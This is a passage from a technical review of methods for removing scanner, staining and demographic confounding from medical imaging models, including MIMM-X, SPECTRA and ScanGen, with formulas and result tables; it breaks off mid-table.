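A further cost arises when one scanner is better than another. Moyer and Golland (2021), in *Harmonization and the Worst Scanner Syndrome*, argue that a scanner-independent prediction can carry no more information about the diagnosis than the least informative scanner provides:

I(diagnosis; prediction) ≤ the smallest I(diagnosis; image) on any one scanner

I is mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Suppose scanner A's images allow a correct diagnosis 95% of the time and scanner B's 80%. If the representation must be independent of the scanner within each diagnosis, the model has to make errors at the same rates on both, so the extra detail from scanner A is wasted. Moyer and Golland state this result for overall independence, assuming that scanner and diagnosis are unrelated, but their proof needs the stricter condition of independence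 within each diagnosis. Overall independence isn't enough because a model that is right 95% of the time on A and 80% on B can still call half the patients diseased on each. They also say that a compromise between full independence and none is probably better than either.

A loss of accuracy after adversarial training can be hard to interpret. *Adjusting for Confounding in Unsupervised Latent Representations of Images* (Glastonbury, Nellåker and colleagues, 2018) used microscope images of breast cancer cells exposed to 92 drug treatments over ten weeks. Adversarial training reduced accuracy at identifying the week from 64% to 36%, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common week. Accuracy at identifying how the drug works fell from 85% to 55%. The team took this second drop as evidence that information about the week had helped identify the drug mechanism. It could equally mean that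 the training had removed biological information, because some drug mechanisms were more common in some weeks.

### When the confounder carries medical information

The case for making the representation blind to a confounder is even weaker when the confounder is a characteristic of the patient, such as age. In *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation*, Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026) object that strict independence from age may discard diagnostic information, because age affects both how the body looks and how likely disease is.

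Their alternative removes only those uses of age that make the network's errors rise or fall steadily from young to old patients. They trained a network on chest X-rays for one pass through the data and measured its error on each image, |p − y|, where p is the predicted probability of disease and y is 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one. The error fell steadily with age among diseased patients and rose among healthy ones, as expected if the network treated old age as a sign of disease. The team fitted a straight line to each trend and added the squares of the two slopes to the loss.

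They trained on younger patients and tested on older ones, with three degrees of age mismatch. Averaged over the three degrees, the rates of true and false positives for enlarged hearts changed by 32% per decade of age with ordinary training, 28% with gradient reversal and 21% with the new penalty. For fluid around the lungs, the figures were 18%, 14% and 8%. The new penalty lowered the AUROC by less than 0.004. At the greatest mismatch, gradient reversal did no better than ordinary training on enlarged hearts.

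So adversarial training protected poorly against a change in patients' ages. It may plausibly have removed diagnostic information too, but the experiment doesn't test this. *Shortcut or Overlap* (2026) suggests that such a loss may be smaller than it looks. Erasing age and sex from chest X-ray representations after training lowered the AUROC, but most of the drop disappeared when patients were compared with others of similar age. Much of the drop therefore came from no longer being able to use the fact that older people are ill more often.

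The objection is weaker for removing scanner identity, which gives a doctor no information about the body. It applies in part to hospital labels, because they also reflect which patients each hospital treats.

### Giving the confounder a part of its own

Subspace splitting, the second approach, doesn't try to erase the confounder. The encoder's output has two parts, z = (z₁, z₂). One classifier predicts the disease from z₁ and another predicts the scanner from z₂. In the version that Müller and Berens tested, the loss is

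L = ½ (L_disease(z₁) + L_scanner(z₂)) + λ D(z₁, z₂)

D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. Without it, nothing would keep scanner information out of z₁, since that information helps to predict the disease in confounded data. The encoder is trained to reduce the errors of both classifiers, whereas in adversarial training it is trained to increase the scanner classifier's error. After training, the diagnosis comes from z₁ alone.

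The scanner information remains in z₂, where it could be useful. For example, Kina and Petersen's correction of the predicted odds requires each new patient's group, and z₂ could supply it for images without headers if they came from the training scanners.

Splitting alone doesn't avoid the 60% limit. If z₂ identifies the scanner perfectly and z₁ is independent of z₂, then z₁ and the predictions are also independent of the scanner. The penalty and the disease loss therefore conflict on strongly confounded data. Resampling removes this conflict because it makes disease and scanner unrelated in the images the penalty is applied to.

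### Three measures of dependence

Distance correlation compares distances between images. For a batch of N images, developers calculate how far apart each pair is in z₁ and, separately, in z₂. They centre each table of distances by subtracting the row and column averages and adding back the overall average, which gives tables A and B. Then

dCov(z₁, z₂) = √( Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ / N² )

dCor(z₁, z₂) = dCov(z₁, z₂) / √( dCov(z₁, z₁) × dCov(z₂, z₂) )

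Distance correlation is high when images that are close together in one part of the representation are also close together in the other. In the full population, it is zero only when the two parts are independent, so it also detects nonlinear relationships. Suppose z₁ has the values 0, 0, 1, 1 for four images. If z₂ has the same values, the distance correlation is 1. If z₂ is 0, 1, 0, 1, it is 0, because knowing z₁ doesn't help predict z₂.

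Mutual information compares how often values of z₁ and z₂ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

MI(z₁, z₂) = average of log [ p(z₁, z₂) / (p(z₁) p(z₂)) ]

It is also zero only under independence. In the worked example, the mutual information between scanner and diagnosis is 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1. For the outputs of an encoder, nobody knows the probabilities in the formula, so developers estimate it with another neural network, T, in a method called mutual information neural estimation (MINE). T receives real pairs, in which z₁ and z₂ come from the same image, and shuffled pairs, in which they come from different images. Training adjusts T to make the following as large as possible:

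MI ≥ average of T over real pairs − log (average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

Training then updates the encoder to reduce this estimate, alternating between T and the encoder. Because the right-hand side is only a lower bound, a poorly trained T can give a low value even when the parts are still strongly related.

The estimate can also fluctuate during training. In *Mutual Information Regularization for Fairness-aware Deep Imaging Representations*, Sadri, DeSilvio and Viswanath trained models to detect glaucoma without depending on race, and to predict the response of rectal cancer to treatment without depending on sex. They summed the fluctuations in the penalty during training. The totals were 20.3 and 4.9 with MINE, and 1.1 and 1.2 with their own method, which calculates how to reduce the mutual information without first estimating its size.

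Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of points using a similarity k, which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD = average k within z₁ + average k within z₂ − 2 × average k between z₁ and z₂

MMD is zero when two sets have the same distribution, so it is a sensible way to check whether images from scanner A and scanner B have similar representations. But Müller and Berens applied it to z₁ and z₂, where it doesn't measure independence. In the example with four images, both versions of z₂ contain two zeros and two ones, so MMD is the same whether z₂ copies z₁ or is unrelated to it.

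### Ten training methods compared

Müller and Berens compared these measures with resampling, with adversarial training and with a baseline that had the two classifiers but no penalty. They also combined resampling with each of the other methods. They used three datasets:

- Handwritten digits, where the task was to separate 0–4 from 5–9 and the confounder was the thickness of the writing.
- Chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the confounder was the patient's sex.
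- Cross-sections of the retina, where the task was to detect drusen, which are small deposits under the retina, and the confounder was an artificial filter that weakened a narrow band of fine detail.

In the training data, 95% of the images followed the link between label and confounder. For example, most X-rays with fluid came from one sex and most without it came from the other. The test sets were the one supplied with each dataset (the original set) and balanced and inverted versions of it. In the inverted versions, 95% of the images had the opposite link.

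Leakage is the accuracy with which a nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the confounder from z₁ on the balanced set, where 50% means that nothing leaked. Adversarial training does not split the representation into parts, so its figures are for the whole representation. The training times are for the X-rays.

| Method | X-ray AUROC, original | X-ray AUROC, inverted | Sex read from z₁ | Minutes to train | Retina AUROC, inverted | Filter read from z₁ |
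|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 | 0.74 | 84% |
| Resampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 | 0.93 | 76% |
| Adversarial, resampling | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 8 | 0.92 | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation, resampling | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 | 0.98 | 55% |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 | 0.97 | 53% |
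| MINE, resampling | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% | 23 | 0.97 | 54% |
| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 5 | 0.82 | 88% |
| MMD, resampling | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% | 1 | 0.93 | 96% |

Every method scored the same on the balanced X-rays as on the original ones. Every method also scored at least 0.98 on the original retinal images, which had no filter. On the balanced retinal images, the baseline scored 0.92 and distance correlation with resampling scored 0.99. Differences on the digits were smaller, with inverted scores of 0.88 for the baseline and 0.98 for the best methods.

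On the X-rays, nearly all the improvement came from resampling. Resampling alone had an inverted score of 0.84, which is indistinguishable from the 0.85 for resampling with distance correlation, since each varied by 0.04 or 0.05 between repetitions. The evidence for adding the distance correlation penalty comes mainly from the retinal images, where the score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 and became much more consistent.

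Distance correlation without resampling hardly improved on the baseline for the X-rays, as you might expect if the penalty conflicts with the disease loss. MINE did well without resampling, but it took 52 minutes on the X-rays and more than eight hours on the digits, while distance correlation with resampling took 3 minutes on each. Resampling also sped up most of the other methods.

Methods with similar AUROC differed in how much information about the confounders leaked into the representation. After resampling alone, sex could still be predicted from z₁ with 67% accuracy and the filter with 80%, although the diagnosis no longer depended much on either. This remaining information would matter if another team trained a new classifier on the same representation using confounded data.

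MMD leaked the most. With resampling, the filter could be predicted from z₁ with 96% accuracy and digit thickness with 98%, both worse than the baseline. Müller and Berens suspect that MMD is sensitive to how the representations are distributed. A simpler explanation is that the penalty makes the two parts more alike, which could add information about the confounder to z₁.

They also varied the strength of the link. On the digits, no method helped much until about 85% of images followed the link, and the best methods gained 0.25 to 0.30 on the inverted test when 98% did. On the retinal images, the gains began at 90–93% and reached 0.40 to 0.50. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70–85%, but adversarial training without resampling got worse above 90%.

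None of these confounders was a real scanner. Sex changes the anatomy in an X-ray, and the filter is one artificial effect applied identically to every affected image, whereas a scanner alters noise, contrast and sharpness together. Each part of the representation also held only two numbers. In some models z₁ collapsed to a single line, which may be enough for a yes-or-no diagnosis but not for a harder task. Each experiment dealt with only one known confounder, so a model could still have relied on another.

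### Several confounders at once

Fay, Cobos and colleagues (2023) had already developed splitting with MINE under the name MIMM. An early test of it came closer to a real site effect. In *Avoiding shortcut-learning by mutual information minimization in deep learning-based MR image processing*, Fay, Yang and colleagues predicted people's sex from 8,326 brain scans. In the training data, 90% of the women came from UK Biobank and 90% of the men from the German National Cohort. When the team reversed this link in the test data, the accuracy of an ordinary model dropped by 15% and that of MIMM by less than 0.1%. Both cohorts were scanned on the same model of Siemens scanner, so the confounder was everything else that differed between them, such as the scan settings and the participants.

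Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, extended the method to several confounders. The encoder's output has one part for the main task and one for each confounder, and a single MINE network estimates the mutual information between the main part and all the others together:

L = γ₀ L₀ + Σᵢ γᵢ Lᵢ + λ MI(main part, confounder parts)

L₀ is the loss for the main task and Lᵢ the loss for confounder i. The weights γ grow for whichever prediction currently has a high loss, so that easy confounders don't dominate training.

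In the first experiment, the task was to distinguish people under 51 from people over 57 on brain scans. Sex and source study were both linked to age group in 90% of the training images. In the second, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays, and the confounders were sex and age. The table gives accuracy on images where the links were the same as in training, inverted or absent.

| Method | Brain, same | Brain, inverted | Brain, balanced | X-ray, same | X-ray, inverted | X-ray, balanced |
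|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.3% | 27.2% | 70.2% | 82.6% | 42.6% | 64.0% |
| Resampling | 91.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% | 77.7% | 70.3% | 76.4% |
| Distance correlation | 96.2% | 41.7% | 73.4% | 87.8% | 42.2% | 69.0% |
| MIMM, one confounder at a time | 74.4% | 45.7% | 58.9% | 87.2% | 51.0% | 71.4% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.8% | 82.6% | 86.3% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

Treating only one of the two confounders failed, as it did when DeGrave's team swapped a single marker on a COVID-19 X-ray. MIMM-X avoided this failure, and its accuracy on brain scans hardly changed across the three tests. But resampling was almost as accurate as MIMM-X on the inverted brain-scan test and nearly five points more accurate on the balanced one. On the X-rays, the two methods were equally accurate except when the old links still held. Fay and colleagues prefer MIMM-X partly because resampling more than tripled the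 number of brain images to process, though resampling usually shortened training in Müller and Berens's tests.

Neither the source study nor sex could be predicted from the main part of MIMM-X on balanced brain scans, with accuracies of 50.0% and 51.8%. On data with the original links, however, MIMM-X's predictions must still have been related to the source study, as any accurate model's would be. If the two age groups are about the same size, predictions independent of the source study could be right for only about 60% of those images, and MIMM-X was right for 84.2%. The penalty seems to have removed the shortcut without reaching the independence it nominally aims for.

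MIMM-X is sensitive to this balance. With neither the changing weights γ nor the second module that weights the confounders, it fell to between 46% and 54% on the three brain tests. With the second module alone, it scored 94.2% on images with the original links and 33.2% on images with inverted links, so it was relying on the shortcut again.

In a third experiment, on X-rays, the team tied only sex to the diagnosis and left age and other lung diseases as they occurred in the data. MIMM-X reached 70.2% on the inverted set, compared with 69.4% for resampling and 57.4% for the baseline. Kurian's objection applies to treating other lung diseases as a confounder, because a disease that often accompanies fluid around the lungs may be a legitimate clue to it.

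## What do images of the same tissue from several scanners add?

Scanner labels show which machine made each image, but different machines usually image different patients. In the ComBat example, the averages on scanners A and B differed by 2.6 units, but the scanner caused only 1 unit of that. If a laboratory scans the same slides on both machines, disease contributes equally to both averages, so they differ only by the scanner's 1 unit, and the laboratory can measure this without knowing the diagnoses.

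Matched images also allow a better training objective, which is to give each slide the same representation on both scanners. Making predictions independent of the scanner capped accuracy at 60% in the worked example, but this objective sets no such cap, whatever the disease rates. It still has the drawback that Moyer and Golland described, because the encoder has to ignore any detail that only the better scanner shows.

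Pathology suits this approach because a glass slide can go through any number of scanners, while every extra CT scan exposes a patient to more radiation.

### The PLISM dataset

*Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models* (Ochi, Komura and colleagues, 2024) describes PLISM, a public collection of matched images. The tissue came from patients who had surgery at the University of Tokyo Hospital. The team made 13 slides, each with samples of the same 46 tissue types, and stained each slide with a different haematoxylin and eosin recipe. They scanned every slide on seven scanners, producing 91 whole-slide images. After alignment, the main part of the dataset shows each of 3,417 tissue locations in all 91 versions. A second part adds photographs from six smartphones.

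For variety, the team chose two recipes for each of six haematoxylin solutions, the one in which the two stains' colours differed most and the one in which they differed least, then added their laboratory's routine stain. Two of the recipes leave the slide in haematoxylin for about 24 hours, which is impractical in a clinic. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* excludes both because their staining is unrealistically intense.

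Two scanners can image the same section, but the team couldn't stain one section in 13 ways, so they used serial sections, which are neighbouring slices of the same block. These share the tissue's structure but not its individual cells. The median alignment error between serial sections was 43 micrometres, about a third of the width of a patch, compared with 1 micrometre between scanner and smartphone images of the same section. An encoder trained to treat stain pairs as identical may therefore learn to ignore small biological differences as well as colour.

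PLISM also has limited variety in manufacturers, since Hamamatsu made four of its seven scanners. *SCORPION* (2025) is smaller but covers a wider range of manufacturers. It has 480 regions from 48 slides, and the same physical tissue in each region was imaged on five scanners from four companies.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give matching images similar representations and non-matching images different ones. The second requirement is needed because an encoder that gave every image the same representation would match all the pairs perfectly but be useless.

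In a common version, the encoder gets one image, the query, and has to pick out its match from a set of candidates. The loss is

loss = −log [ e^(s(query, match)/τ) / Σ e^(s(query, candidate)/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity of two representations and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The sum runs over all candidates, including the match, and τ is a small number that magnifies differences in similarity. The fraction in brackets works as the probability of choosing the match.

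Suppose τ is 0.07, the match has a similarity of 0.9 and the only other candidate has a similarity of 0.8. The fraction is then 0.81 and the loss is 0.21. If training lowers the wrong candidate's similarity to 0.6, the fraction rises to 0.99 and the loss falls to 0.01.

### How SPECTRA works

*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* applies this idea to existing pathology foundation models, using PLISM. The method, published in November 2026, is called SPECTRA. It treats each combination of scanner and stain as one condition, and each training step goes as follows:

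1. Draw two conditions and 900 places in the tissue at random, which gives 1,800 images.
2. Take the image of one place under the first condition as the query. The candidates are the 900 images made under the second condition, one of which shows the same place.
3. Calculate the loss for this query, then do the same for every other place and with the two conditions swapped.
4. Change the trainable weights slightly to lower the average loss.

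The choice of candidates in the second step matters most. In SPECTRA, the match and the 899 wrong candidates all share one condition, so the encoder can't rule any of them out by recognising the scanner or stain. If the candidates also included images made under the query's own condition, the encoder could rule those out that way, because the match never comes from that condition. Training would then reward the encoder for recognising the scanner or stain.

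Encoding the scanner even makes the match harder to tell from wrong candidates. The method rescales every representation to the same length before comparing them, so a larger scanner component leaves a smaller one for the tissue. If the scanner took up half of the squared length, the gap of 0.1 between the match and the wrong candidate in the example above would shrink to 0.05, and the fraction would fall from 0.81 to 0.67.

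SPECTRA leaves the encoder's original weights fixed and trains a low-rank adapter, a small correction to them. A layer of the encoder multiplies its input by a large table of weights, W. The adapter replaces W with

W + B × A

where B has only 32 columns and A only 32 rows. If W is 1,536 by 1,536, it contains about 2.4 million weights, while A and B together contain about 98,000, or 4% as many. Across the seven encoders, the adapters amounted to between 2.7% and 4.4% of the encoder's size. After training, the developers add the correction to W, so the finished encoder is no larger or slower than before.

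They trained without diagnoses on five scanners and ten stains, and held back the other two scanners and three stains for testing.

### What SPECTRA changed

The table shows each model before and after fine-tuning. The robustness index is the average over PathoROB's three datasets. The retrieval columns give the share of images for which the encoder picked the right match out of 256 candidates, when only the scanner or only the stain differed. The last column is the average AUROC over 38 tasks, such as predicting mutations, on tumour slides from CPTAC, a public collection.

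| Model | Robustness index | Retrieval across scanners | Retrieval across stains | AUROC on CPTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 → 0.836 | 86% → 99% | 70% → 90% | 0.649 → 0.687 |
| OpenMidnight 1.1 | 0.600 → 0.888 | 87% → 99% | 68% → 91% | 0.660 → 0.678 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 → 0.907 | 94% → 100% | 76% → 91% | 0.675 → 0.698 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.908 | 75% → 99% | 56% → 88% | 0.664 → 0.690 |
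| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 → 0.906 | 98% → 99% | 83% → 91% | 0.673 → 0.690 |
| Virchow | 0.815 → 0.890 | 76% → 100% | 60% → 93% | 0.661 → 0.684 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 → 0.909 | 85% → 99% | 70% → 90% | 0.679 → 0.688 |

The index rose for every model, and the weakest gained most. The retrieval tests used only images made with a held-back scanner or stain, but these showed the same places in the tissue as the training images. The tests are good evidence that the adapters work on new equipment, but little evidence that they work on new tissue. Retrieval across stains stayed harder, as expected when the two images show different cells.

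PathoROB tests new tissue, and training on slides from one Tokyo hospital improved the index on slides from other medical centres. Much of the difference between the representations of slides from these centres therefore probably comes from staining and scanning.

The developers used the same index to decide when to stop training. They measured it every 50 steps and kept an early version whose score was within 0.007 of the best so far. The version they kept always came from step 100, 150 or 200. They acknowledge that this makes the reported gains optimistic. The bias is probably small compared with the gains, because each choice was among only a few versions and three repeated runs gave nearly the same scores. The bias matters more when comparing SPECTRA with an alternative whose score differs by 0.01.

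The other benchmarks were not used to make that choice, so their results are better evidence that the encoders became more useful. AUROC on CPTAC rose for all seven models, by 0.009 to 0.038. The correlation between predicted and measured gene activity also rose for all seven, but only by 0.002 to 0.017, and Virchow's gain was within the variation between training runs.

Calibration got worse for some models after fine-tuning. The developers grouped predictions by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident and right 75% of the time, the error is 15 percentage points. The average error rose for four of the seven models, and for Midnight-12k, Virchow2 and UNI2-h the rise was larger than the variation between runs. UNI2-h had the largest single increase, from 8.4 to 23.4 points on a breast cancer dataset with only 132 test images, although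 it classified those images slightly better than before. Anyone who adopts a fine-tuned encoder should recheck its probabilities, especially since Thiringer and colleagues found that predicted probabilities drift between scanners even when AUROC doesn't.

Accuracy on a 32-class task that uses TCGA slides also fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. Each TCGA institution supplied only some types of cancer, so recognising the institution helps to identify the class, and an encoder that stops recognising it should score lower. But accuracy would also drop if fine-tuning had removed biological information, and the developers say that their experiments can't distinguish the two explanations. Repeating the task with preserved-site cross-validation would help to tell them apart.

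A classifier could identify the centre from CONCHv1.5's representations, but none of these scores shows whether one could still identify the centre or the scanner from the new representations.

### Correcting only the classifier

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, had already used matched scans in a method called ScanGen. They left the encoder alone and inserted a small trainable network between it and the classifier. The task was to predict from lung cancer slides whether the tumour had a mutation in the gene EGFR. The small network learned from two sources at once: 1,144 public slides with known mutation status, and matched scans with the loss

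loss = (1 − α) × d(same specimen, different scanners)² + α × max(0, r − d(different specimens, same scanner))²

Here d is the distance between two representations. The first term pulls scans of the same specimen together. The second separates scans of different specimens from the same scanner until they are at least r apart, which breaks up clusters of images from one scanner. The weight α was between 0.12 and 0.21.

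The matched collection had 323 specimens, each scanned on six scanners. Only 54 were used to train the network, with 45 used to tune it and 224 to test it. With ScanGen, predictions for the same specimen varied less between scanners for all five foundation models tested. The measure of variation fell by 69% for Phikon but only 8% for GigaPath. AUROC rose by 0.011 to 0.034, so predictions became more consistent without becoming less accurate.

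Part of the improvement in these percentages could come from raw scores moving further from zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. The measure divides the standard deviation of a specimen's raw scores by the absolute value of their average, so the same gap between scores gives a smaller variation when the average is further from zero. For example, scores of 0.1 and 0.3 give a variation of 0.5, while 3.1 and 3.3 give 0.03.

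Agreement improved with each scanner added to training, up to about five. The least useful combinations most often included both Leica Aperio scanners, and Carloni and colleagues conclude that variety among scanners matters. By that standard, SPECTRA's training set is narrow, because three of its five scanners are Hamamatsu models.

In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) argue that matching the representations isn't enough, because the rest of the network can amplify a small remaining difference. They add a second penalty, on the difference between the final predictions for two scans of the same slide. They trained on pairs from two scanners and tested the resulting model on scans from five. For many test patients, they also had another section of the same tumour, which a British laboratory had cut to a different thickness,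 stained and scanned.

The experiments used eight foundation models and a total of 27,042 slide images from 6,155 patients. The tasks were to predict survival from bowel cancer and whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. With every model, predictions for the same patient became much more consistent. In the lymph node task, the share of slide pairs that got the same label rose from 83% to 97% with Virchow2, and the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.73.

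Too much weight on consistency lowered accuracy. The best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the model and task, so developers need separate data to tune it. Henriksen and colleagues consider their method better than ScanGen because it improved more with two scanners than ScanGen did with six. Their claim is plausible, but the two studies used different cancers and measures of consistency.

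Both methods must be retrained for every new task, whereas SPECTRA produces an encoder that can be used for any task. But they also correct the classifier, which SPECTRA leaves to whoever trains it.

### A similar result without a published method

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, which Alexandre Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv released in July 2026, also changes the encoder. Its method raised the average robustness index across ten foundation models from 0.72 to 0.87. SPECTRA was also applied to five of these models, and the two methods' final scores on each differ by at most 0.03.

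SPECTRA's developers noted in September 2026 that the paper had no methods section and didn't specify the loss, the training images or how the team paired them. Waiv has released two of the ten encoders, Phaet and Mascaret, so others can test those, but without the missing details they can't repeat the training or apply it to another model.

The headline 43% improvement in usefulness across three benchmarks is based on the models' ranks. The underlying gains are smaller. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and the average correlation with gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. A few models got slightly worse on one benchmark.

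Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's representations of lymph node slides from five Dutch hospitals clustered by scanner. Three hospitals that used the same 3DHistech scanner model formed a single cluster, even though their slides came from separate laboratories. The other two hospitals, each with a different scanner, formed their own clusters. After fine-tuning, representations from different hospitals mixed and separated into tumour and normal tissue instead. Filiot and colleagues report that the training used no slides from these hospitals.

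They also plotted PLISM images from different scanners and found that changing the scanner seemed to shift all the representations in roughly the same direction. The team doubts that subtracting this shift would be enough, because fine-tuning made matching across scanners more accurate from much earlier layers of the encoder onwards. That experiment compares the encoder before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't test how well subtraction would work. *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) is more optimistic about correcting the output of an unchanged encoder, and finds that regions within a slide provide useful information for the correction.

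Laboratories without matched scans could try altering images artificially. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on strongly altered images and found fewer signs of the source dataset in the representations (*Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*).

### Losing robustness in a smaller model

Large encoders are slow, so developers often distil them by training a small network (the student) to reproduce the outputs of the large one (the teacher). *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Gao, Kwon and Ramirez, November 2026) tested whether the student keeps the teacher's robustness to scanner differences.

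The team trained models to distinguish dividing cells from lookalikes in breast cancer, using 4,435 cells from 150 cases, 50 from each of three scanners. They trained on two scanners and tested on the third, holding out each scanner in turn. They measured F1, which combines the share of dividing cells that the model finds with the share of its positive calls that are right. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the threshold for calling a cell positive.

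The table gives F1 on the unseen scanner for two students of the encoder H-optimus-0. ConvNeXt-T is the larger and more recent of the two.

| Stage | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained without a teacher | 0.711 | 0.736 |
| Student after distillation | 0.725 | 0.765 |
| Same student, threshold corrected | 0.762 | 0.801 |
| Same student, threshold and stored statistics corrected | 0.777 | not applicable |
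| Student retrained with images from the new scanner | 0.788 | 0.805 |
| Teacher | 0.814 | 0.814 |

Distillation improved ResNet-18's AUROC but hardly changed its F1. The student had learned to rank cells more like its teacher, but its scores had shifted on the new scanner, so the old threshold no longer suited them. Gao and colleagues corrected this by adding one constant to all the student's raw scores, chosen so that the student's average predicted probability equalled the teacher's on the same unlabelled images. Five images were enough to bring the F1 within 0.005 of the value obtained with a threshold chosen using expert labels.

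For the second correction, the team used images from the new scanner to re-estimate the averages and spreads that ResNet-18 stores during training and uses to rescale its internal signals. ConvNeXt-T stores no such statistics. The last correction, retraining the student on unlabelled images from the new scanner, brought ConvNeXt-T to within 0.009 of its teacher. ConvNeXt-T also classified cells 98 times as fast as the teacher.

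A simpler way to set the threshold is to keep the share of positive calls the same as on the old scanners. For ResNet-18, this worked almost as well when the true share of dividing cells stayed similar. When the team changed the true share to 20% or 60%, F1 was 0.061 to 0.083 lower than with the teacher. Like ComBat run without the diagnosis, this method treats a real difference in disease as a scanner effect.

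The scanners in this study imaged different cases, so some of the loss may be due to differences in the patients or in how their tissue was prepared. The study also covers only one type of cancer and three scanners, and it didn't distil an encoder that had gone through training like SPECTRA's.

### What rescanning cannot correct

Matched images reveal only the effects of steps that differ between them. The table compares the three kinds of matched image in this section.

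| Source of difference between hospitals | Same slide, other scanner | Serial section, other stain (PLISM) | Section from another laboratory (Henriksen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Same | Same | Same |
| Surgery and fixation | Same | Same | Same |
| Thickness of the section | Same | Nominally the same | Different |
| Staining | Same | Different | Different |
| Scanner | Different | Same or different | Different |

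Both images in a pair come from the same block of tissue, so they cannot differ in which surgeon removed the tumour or how long the tissue was left before it went into formalin. Training on such pairs therefore does not teach an encoder to ignore the effects of these factors. It may even make the encoder represent them more clearly, since they can help identify which place in the tissue an image shows.

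*HERO* (2026), which introduces another pathology encoder, describes PLISM as a narrower test than PathoROB. The two can rank encoders differently. Before fine-tuning, H-optimus-0 found the right match across scanners 98% of the time on PLISM, compared with 85% for Virchow2, but Virchow2 had the higher robustness index on PathoROB.

Differences between patients are the hardest to deal with because they are biological. Even if the scanners matched perfectly, for example, the University of Chicago's breast cancer patients in TCGA would have the same ancestry, and a classifier could still link features of their tumours to whatever outcome was common at that hospital.

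## Does locating the confounder inside a model make it controllable?

If developers know which part of a representation holds the scanner signal, they may be able to change only that part. Researchers call such a deliberate change an intervention. Subspace splitting assigns the scanner signal to one part of the representation during training, while other methods search a trained encoder for the part that already holds it.

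### What control would require

Suppose the scanner shifts every representation z along one direction v, a list of numbers with length 1. The amount of scanner signal in an image is then z · v, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A developer could remove this amount, fix it at the same value c for every patient, or vary it by an amount a:

removed: z − (z · v) v

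fixed: z − (z · v) v + c v

varied: z + a v

Varying the scanner signal shows how much the diagnosis depends on it. If the last layer multiplies the representation by weights w, adding a × v to the representation, where v is the signal's direction, changes the disease score by a × (w · v). A hospital could score each patient with the signal set to scanner A's usual value and then to scanner B's, and ask a radiologist to look again whenever the predicted label changes.

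Finding a direction that predicts the scanner doesn't guarantee any of this. To count as control, an intervention should pass four tests:

1. A new classifier trained on the edited representations can no longer identify the scanner.
2. A classifier can still detect the disease from them about as well as before, on images where the scanner is no clue.
3. Larger edits have larger effects.
4. The intervention also works on scanners that the developers didn't use to find the direction.

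An edit has to remove information about the scanner while preserving information about the disease. Both need to be measured, because replacing every representation with zeros would remove all the scanner information, and making no edit would preserve all the disease information. The classifier used to detect remaining scanner information should be nonlinear, since a small neural network could still identify sex from chest X-ray representations after a linear method had been used to remove that information.

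When only a linear layer follows a single edit, the score changes in exact proportion to the edit's size. The third test is therefore informative mainly when more layers follow or when developers switch off a growing number of features. If performance then changes erratically, the edit is probably disturbing something other than the scanner signal.

Removing the direction that separates scanner A from scanner B may not remove the effect of a new scanner, C. For example, if switching from A to B changes only the first number in a model's representation and switching from A to C changes only the second, removing the first number leaves the difference between A and C unchanged.

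There is some evidence that such directions exist. For example, *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* reports a common shift between scanners, but its plots show only two dimensions of the representation, for slides with a single stain.

### A disease direction at right angles to the confounder

*AI-based association analysis for medical imaging using latent-space geometric confounder correction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the confounder's labels while the encoder is training. The method keeps the confounder in the representation and looks for a disease direction at right angles to the confounder's direction. Medical Image Analysis later published the paper (BIGR, 2025).

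The model is an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses the image into a representation and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. Erasing the confounder would make the rebuilt images worse. A brain scan, for example, is hard to redraw without information about the person's age. The method instead learns a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, by minimising

loss = rebuilding error + λ ( −|r(score, target)| + η |r(score, confounder)| )

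Here r is the correlation across the images in a batch, and Liu and colleagues set η to 2. "At right angles" therefore means uncorrelated in the data. If the target and the confounder are themselves correlated, this limits the score:

|r(score, target)| ≤ √(1 − r(target, confounder)²)

In the opening example, the correlation between scanner and diagnosis is 0.8, so the limit is 0.6. Suppose an ideal encoder produces two numbers. The first is 1 for disease and 0 for health, and the second is 1 for scanner A and 0 for scanner B. The best score that is uncorrelated with the scanner is the first number minus 0.8 times the second.

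| Group | Patients | Representation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A, ill | 450 | (1, 1) | 0.2 |
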